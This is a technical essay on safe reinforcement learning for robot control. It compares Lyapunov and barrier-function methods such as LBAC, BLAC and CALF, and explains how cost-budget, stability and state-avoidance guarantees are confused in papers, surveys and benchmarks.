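If an obstacle stands free and paths depend continuously on where they start, no controller can bring every starting point safely to an asymptotically stable goal. If every point on a closed ring round the obstacle did reach the goal without touching the obstacle, the ring would move through free space and shrink into a small neighbourhood of the goal. But the ring cannot shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, just as a rubber band round a post cannot come off sideways. At least one starting point must therefore fail. A good design can reduce the failures to a thin line of states, from which any disturbance frees the system. A controller can also break continuity, for example by choosing at random whether to pass on the left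 or the right.

### One function for both purposes

One way to avoid a conflict between two functions is to use only one. Du, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, look for a function V that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, at least ĉ at unsafe states and below ĉ at safe ones. "Unsafe" includes states from which a collision has become inevitable. Some policy must also satisfy

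E[V(x′)] ≤ (1 − λ) V(x)

for a constant λ > 0 at every state except the goal. Without randomness, V falls at every step, so a run that starts below ĉ can never reach an unsafe state and must approach the goal. The level set V < ĉ now has the shape of the safe region by construction.

When the system is random, V falls only on average, so the guarantee is weaker. The probability that V ever reaches ĉ is at most V(x₀)/ĉ, by a standard inequality for quantities that do not rise on average. If V(x₀) is half of ĉ, the condition alone does not rule out a 50% chance of reaching an unsafe state.

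Du and colleagues use expected discounted future cost as V, with the distance to the goal as the cost per step. This choice of V makes more sense than the distance itself because a quadrotor that has to climb over a wall must first move away from its goal. The distance then rises, but the expected future cost can fall all along the detour.

A large terminal cost C for entering an unsafe state separates safe states from unsafe ones. In the experiment, γ is 0.999, an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the cost per step within the flight area is at most about 4.2. A run that reaches the goal safely therefore has a total discounted cost of at most about 760. In the theory, an unsafe state incurs C = 2,000 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 2 million, or at least 1.6 million as seen from up to 200 steps earlier. The threshold ĉ = 2,000 lies between the totals for safe and unsafe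 runs. But because V is an expectation, a state from which one run in 2,000 crashes would still count as safe.

Their main theorem replaces the decrease at every state with an average over the N steps of an episode:

E[ V(x′) 1(x′) − V(x) 1(x) ] < −α₄ E[ c(x) 1(x) ]

Here c is the cost, α₄ is a positive constant, and 1(x) equals 1 while the system is neither at the goal nor in an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. According to the theorem, a run that starts in a safe state reaches the goal within N steps and stays safe.

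The condition does not guarantee that the system reaches the goal. As in the theorem behind LAC, the intermediate changes in V cancel, so the condition requires only that V fall over an episode by at least α₄ times the total cost. A quadrotor that covers half the distance to its goal and then hovers satisfies this if α₄ is small enough. The published proof takes N to be the last step at which the system can still be outside both the goal and the unsafe region, and shows that N is finite, but in the theorem N is the fixed length of an episode. If the inequality held for every N with the same α₄, it would rule out the hovering quadrotor, but training on 200-step episodes cannot establish that it does.

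The learning algorithm, the Lyapunov barrier actor-critic (LBAC), adds the inequality to the training of its critic, which estimates V. The actor only minimises the critic's estimate. Training may therefore satisfy the inequality by changing the critic's estimates without changing how the quadrotor behaves.

Du and colleagues first show the conflict they want to avoid between separate Lyapunov and barrier functions. A controller that used both flew the quadrotor up to the wall in front of its target, where it got stuck. They also tried to learn the two functions as separate critics, but training did not converge.

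They then trained LBAC and three other model-free methods five times each in simulation. LBAC and two of the others converged within 2,300 episodes, while the fourth had not converged after 3,000. LBAC caused the fewest collisions during training. The boundary V = ĉ moved closer to the edges of the obstacles as training continued, but the critic still classified some unsafe corners as safe. In simulated tests from a range of starting positions, quadrotors that started in the safe region reached the goal. Du and colleagues also flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor from heights of 0.35 and 1.2 metres, and report that LBAC reached the target and avoided obstacles better than the other methods.

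The layout of the test may have helped. The wall stands on a forbidden zone near the floor, and the other obstacle touches the edge of the flight area, so no ring of starting points can surround either one. The argument that some starting point must fail therefore doesn't apply here, and a free-standing pillar would have been a harder test.

### Two functions and a backup controller

Zhao and colleagues keep the barrier and Lyapunov functions separate and plan for conflict between their conditions. Their barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic (BLAC) starts from an approximate model of the system and learns the model's error with a Gaussian process. The designer supplies the barrier functions, while a neural network learns the Lyapunov function L as a discounted future cost. The policy must satisfy the barrier conditions and reduce L by a fixed fraction.

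BLAC averages only the violations of these conditions, counting any slack as zero. A large decrease in the Lyapunov function at one state therefore can't offset an increase at another, as it can in LAC. If the average violation is zero, the policy satisfies the conditions at every sampled state, according to the learned model. This is closer to Lyapunov's theorem, but it doesn't cover the states between the samples, and gradient descent may not reduce the violation to zero.

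Zhao and colleagues rely on the theorem behind LAC for stability, but acknowledge that it gives only convergence. They intend the stricter decrease condition to close this gap. The proof also requires L to be at most a fixed multiple of the present cost. They infer this from the costs being bounded, but it doesn't follow, because a system that passes through its target and leaves again has zero present cost at the target and a positive future cost.

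When the policy cannot satisfy both kinds of condition, a backup controller takes over. It solves a quadratic program in which the barrier conditions are constraints, while the decrease of L is only part of the objective. Safety therefore has priority, but the program allows violations of the barrier conditions at a penalty, because otherwise it might have no solution.

Zhao and colleagues tested BLAC on two simulated tasks, training each algorithm ten times. In one, a unicycle had to reach a destination among free-standing round obstacles, while an unmodeled disturbance changed its speed by an amount that depended on its heading. The unicycle did get trapped beside the obstacles. The backup controller then drove it with the largest allowed input until it was far enough away or a time limit expired. This sudden switch of controller is one way to get around the ring argument.

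In the other task, the fourth car in a line of five had to stay between 9 and 10 units behind the third without hitting the fifth. The agent earned a bonus anywhere in that range, so it did not need to converge to a single distance. If the car came too close to the fifth, the backup controller took over until the car left the danger area.

BLAC earned the highest reward on both tasks and broke the safety limits much less often than LAC, CPO and two Lagrangian methods. Part of this advantage comes from its model and ready-made barrier functions, which the other methods lack. A fairer comparison is with a version of BLAC that lacks only the stability condition. That version earned less reward, which suggests that the condition helps the system reach its target. In the car task, violations fell quickly to zero with or without the condition.

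Zhao and colleagues measure stability by total reward. A high total shows that the unicycle approached its destination, but they did not push it away to see whether it would come back. In both tasks, the action affects the barrier function immediately, as when a controller sets a car's speed directly. With an accelerator and brakes, an action changes the speed first and then the distance, so a controller that waits until the distance is short may brake too late.

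## How are the two guarantees confused, and how can a reader tell which one a paper proves?

Papers on cost limits and papers on stability share much of their vocabulary, so readers can easily mistake one guarantee for the other. Most of the confusion comes from the words "safe", "Lyapunov", "stable" and "convergent".

### What "safe" can mean

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow and his co-authors call a policy safe "if it satisfies the cumulative cost constraints of the CMDP". Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety "in terms of stability guarantees", so for them a safe agent stays in the region of attraction. In work on barrier functions, safety means avoiding forbidden states, as when Kushwaha and Biron require that the state "will never enter any unsafe set".

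Suppose a warehouse robot has to return to its charger and keep out of one aisle. Safety could mean staying within a cost budget, being stable, or avoiding every forbidden state, and a robot can meet one of these definitions without meeting all three. A robot that cuts through the aisle in one run out of a hundred may still be within its cost budget. A robot that crosses the aisle on the way but always settles at the charger may be stable. A robot that circles the rest of the warehouse forever avoids every forbidden state but never settles at the charger.

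*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects five definitions of safety, ranging from the dictionary's, freedom from danger, to obedience to human wishes. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition is the closest to stability. It requires that the agent can reach each state it visits from any other state it visits, so that no mistake is permanent. This only means that the agent can return to an earlier state, whereas an asymptotically stable closed loop does return to its equilibrium after a small enough disturbance.

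### Two functions called "Lyapunov"

Control theorists use Lyapunov functions to prove stability, but Chow and his co-authors use them to bound a cost. The post in which Meta AI (2019) announced the method described Lyapunov functions as a concept that control theorists use "to analyze the stability of dynamical systems, to guarantee safety". This is accurate because the post had already defined safety in terms of constraints, but a control engineer who skipped that definition could easily think the method guarantees stability.

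A reader can tell which guarantee a paper proves from the conditions on the function. If they include a budget, the function bounds a cost. If they require the function to be zero only at an equilibrium and to decrease everywhere else, it proves stability.

### "Stable" and "convergent" training

In reinforcement learning, "stability" and "convergence" often describe the training process rather than the system that the policy controls. Chow and colleagues warn that the Lagrangian method can run into "numerical stability issues", meaning trouble in the search for a policy. Wachi and colleagues mark some algorithms as safe "after convergence", meaning after training has settled. In control theory, "after convergence" would suggest that the state has reached its equilibrium.

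Lee and colleagues give a small example of what they call learning instability. An agent is in a state with a failure state on its left and a second state on its right. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and returns to the first state with probability 0.7. Every move costs 1, so the agent prefers short runs. The probability of failure may not exceed 0.85, a loose limit that reveals the instability.

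If the agent always chooses right, it fails with probability 0.59. It then considers choosing left once and right from then on. That plan fails with probability 0.82, which is within the limit, and the run is shorter on average, so the agent switches its policy to left. But always choosing left fails with probability 0.89, so the agent switches back to right, and the cycle repeats forever. Lee and colleagues conclude that "Dynamic programming is therefore unstable".

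The oscillation is between two policies. Under either one, every run ends at the goal or in failure with probability one, so the closed loop doesn't oscillate forever. Conversely, training can converge to a controller that makes the state grow, as policy-gradient training with strong discounting does in the earlier example x′ = 2x + u.

A review can make learning stability look like closed-loop stability. Gu and colleagues write that the Lyapunov methods in two papers by Chow and his co-authors guarantee a "safe policy and learning stability". "Learning stability" might refer to the proof, for finite problems, that performance never falls from one policy to the next. Elsewhere in the review, Gu and colleagues cite the same papers as examples of Lyapunov functions "for RL stability and safety". Neither paper proves closed-loop stability, but without the word "learning", a reader would reasonably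 suppose that they do.

### How surveys sort the methods

Of the three surveys discussed here, the review by Gu and colleagues does the least to separate the two guarantees. It groups Lyapunov methods into one family, which includes both Perkins and Barto's work on stability and Chow and colleagues' work on cost. However, it correctly says that Berkenkamp and colleagues' method guarantees stability.

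Kushwaha and Biron separate the two guarantees in their table of Lyapunov methods, which puts methods that enlarge a region of attraction (ROA) in one class and methods that keep a CMDP within its budget in another. Their discussion is less careful. They write that the CMDP methods, together with related projection and shielding methods, "can enforce hard safety at execution time", although a limit on expected cost allows individual violations. They also write that many methods need "a known safe baseline (or a seed ROA)" to begin learning, and they cite both Berkenkamp and colleagues and Chow and colleagues. Berkenkamp and colleagues' method needs a policy that stabilises the system near its equilibrium, whereas Chow and colleagues' method needs one that meets a budget.

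Wachi and colleagues sort methods by the form of the constraint. They separate limits on an expectation from limits that hold with probability one, a distinction that the phrase "hard safety" obscures. Their table has columns for optimality and safety but none for stability, which is reasonable in a survey of constraints. It lists Berkenkamp and colleagues next to barrier methods, among constraints that must hold at every step with probability one. This placement reflects their guarantee that the state never leaves the region of attraction, but a reader who knew the method only from this table would not learn that it also guarantees convergence to the equilibrium.

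The survey also shows how a budget can look like a stricter guarantee. Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on expected discounted cost can be rewritten as a limit on the expected cost of each step. The limit at each step is the budget that remains, η, which changes according to

η′ = (η − c) / γ

where c is the cost just incurred. As long as the agent incurs no cost, η grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, the same growth that a constraint Lyapunov function permits. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 5 becomes 13.7 after 100 steps without cost. Since no step in their set-up can cost more than 1, the limit then rules out nothing at the next step. The rewritten constraint applies at every step, but it is no stricter than the original one.

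There is still a good case for using "safe" broadly. A person standing next to a robot may be hurt because it falls over, enters a forbidden area or collides too often, and it matters little to them which guarantee was missing. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to return to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane after an exploratory action. Stability is a large part of safety here, and a survey that covered only methods with cost budgets would leave out methods the car needs.

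This argument works for the title of a survey, where "safe" names a purpose. An author who uses the word broadly still needs a narrower term when stating a theorem, because methods with the same purpose can have different guarantees.

### Why benchmarks hide the difference

A good benchmark could reveal a missing guarantee even if the paper's wording did not, but most comparisons in safe reinforcement learning rely on cost totals. Wachi and colleagues recommend four open-source collections of algorithms, FSRL, OSRL, SafePO and OmniSafe, and note that these mostly implement constraints on cumulative cost, either in expectation or with probability one. The natural scores for such algorithms are the mean return and the mean total cost per episode. Gu and colleagues note that a budget of zero may lead to poor rewards, which gives designers a reason to choose budgets that tolerate some violations.

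Episodes are also short, lasting between 15 and 500 steps in the MuJoCo experiments of Chow and colleagues. Suppose a deviation of 0.01 grows by 1% per step, and the cost is 1 whenever the deviation exceeds 1. After 200 steps the deviation is only 0.07. If the episode then ends and the simulator resets the system, the policy can run for 10,000 episodes, or two million steps, without a violation. Without resets, the deviation would cross the limit at step 463, which is 23 seconds at 20 steps per second.

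An unstable policy may look safer than a stable one when judged by cost, because some tasks end the episode when the robot falls. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step above a speed limit, the budget is 25 and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that stays upright and breaks the limit on 4% of its steps has a total cost of 40, which is over budget. A robot that breaks the limit on 10% of its steps and falls at step 200 has a total cost of 20, which is within budget. The fall would probably lower the second robot's return.

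Mean scores also don't measure recovery if nothing disturbs the system. Two policies that follow the same path have the same return and cost, even if one would correct a sideways push and the other would continue along a shifted path. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to push the system by a known amount and let it run without a reset.

Some simulators allow this. Kushwaha and Biron compare several benchmark suites, including Safety Gym, which OpenAI released for safe exploration under constraints, and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. They consider another suite, Safe-Control-Gym, the most suitable for Lyapunov and barrier methods. It includes a cart and pole and several quadrotors, with tasks such as hovering at a fixed point, and lets the user add constraints and apply external forces during a run. Yet only one of the more than fifty methods in the review's summary tables is listed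 with Safe-Control-Gym. Using the suite also guarantees little by itself, because an experimenter can apply random forces and still report only the mean return.

### Questions to put to a claim

A paper's vocabulary and scores don't show which guarantee it proves, so a reader has to look at the theorem and its assumptions. A useful first check is whether the problem statement names an equilibrium. Chow and colleagues define their problem with eight items, none of which is an equilibrium, so their constraint cannot require the system to return to one. Uniform ultimate boundedness (UUB) is the exception among stability notions, because it doesn't need an equilibrium either.

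If there is a function, a reader can next check whether it decreases at every state in a region, decreases only on average, or only bounds a sum. A reader can also check whether the proof assumes that runs end. Wachi and colleagues write all seven of their constraints for episodes of a fixed length, although they note that the main ideas extend to infinite ones. As written, even a constraint that holds at every step with probability one does not apply after the last step.

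A guarantee can cover many starting states without being about stability. Lee and colleagues want their agent to respect the limit on failure in every state where some action allows it, and to choose the least unsafe action elsewhere. This is much more than a CMDP requires, but it concerns the probability of reaching a failure state and doesn't require the system to return to an equilibrium.

The probability in a guarantee can also mislead readers. Berkenkamp and colleagues guarantee stability with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the error bound on the learned model is wrong, not the fraction of runs that may fail. Every run from the certified region converges if the bound is right, but the certificate may fail for many runs at once if it is wrong. By contrast, a limit on expected cost can allow some runs to fail even when the model is exact.

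Finally, a proof may not apply to the neural network the authors trained, as with the methods of Chow and colleagues. Kushwaha and Biron warn of a similar problem with learned Lyapunov functions, which may appear to prove stability in the states the current policy visits but fail elsewhere.

The table applies these questions to six methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Equilibrium named? | What must the function do? | Termination assumed? | Which starts? | Expectation or every run? | Proved for the trained network? |
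|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration, in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* | No | Bound a sum of costs | Yes | One, x₀ | Expectation | No, only for a finite problem with a known model |
| Action projection, by Chow and colleagues | No | Bound a discounted sum of costs | No, discounting keeps the sum finite | One, x₀ | Expectation | No |
| Certified region of attraction, by Berkenkamp and colleagues | Yes | Decrease at every state in the region except the equilibrium | No | Every state in the region | Every run, if the model's error bound holds | Yes in the theorem, but the experiment used a weaker error bound |
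| Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC) | Yes, or a moving target | Decrease on average | No, but the state's distribution must settle | Every state with cost up to some b | Expectation | No |
| LSAC and LCPO, the UUB algorithms | No | Decrease on average while the constraint function is above its bound | No, but the state's distribution must settle | Every state in some region | Expectation | No |
| CALF | Yes, with a goal region around it | Decrease at each successful update of the critic | No | Every state, if the fallback policy works from everywhere | Every run | Yes, because the fallback takes over when updates fail |

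Only CALF and the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues guarantee where every run ends up, and both require the designer to supply a working policy.
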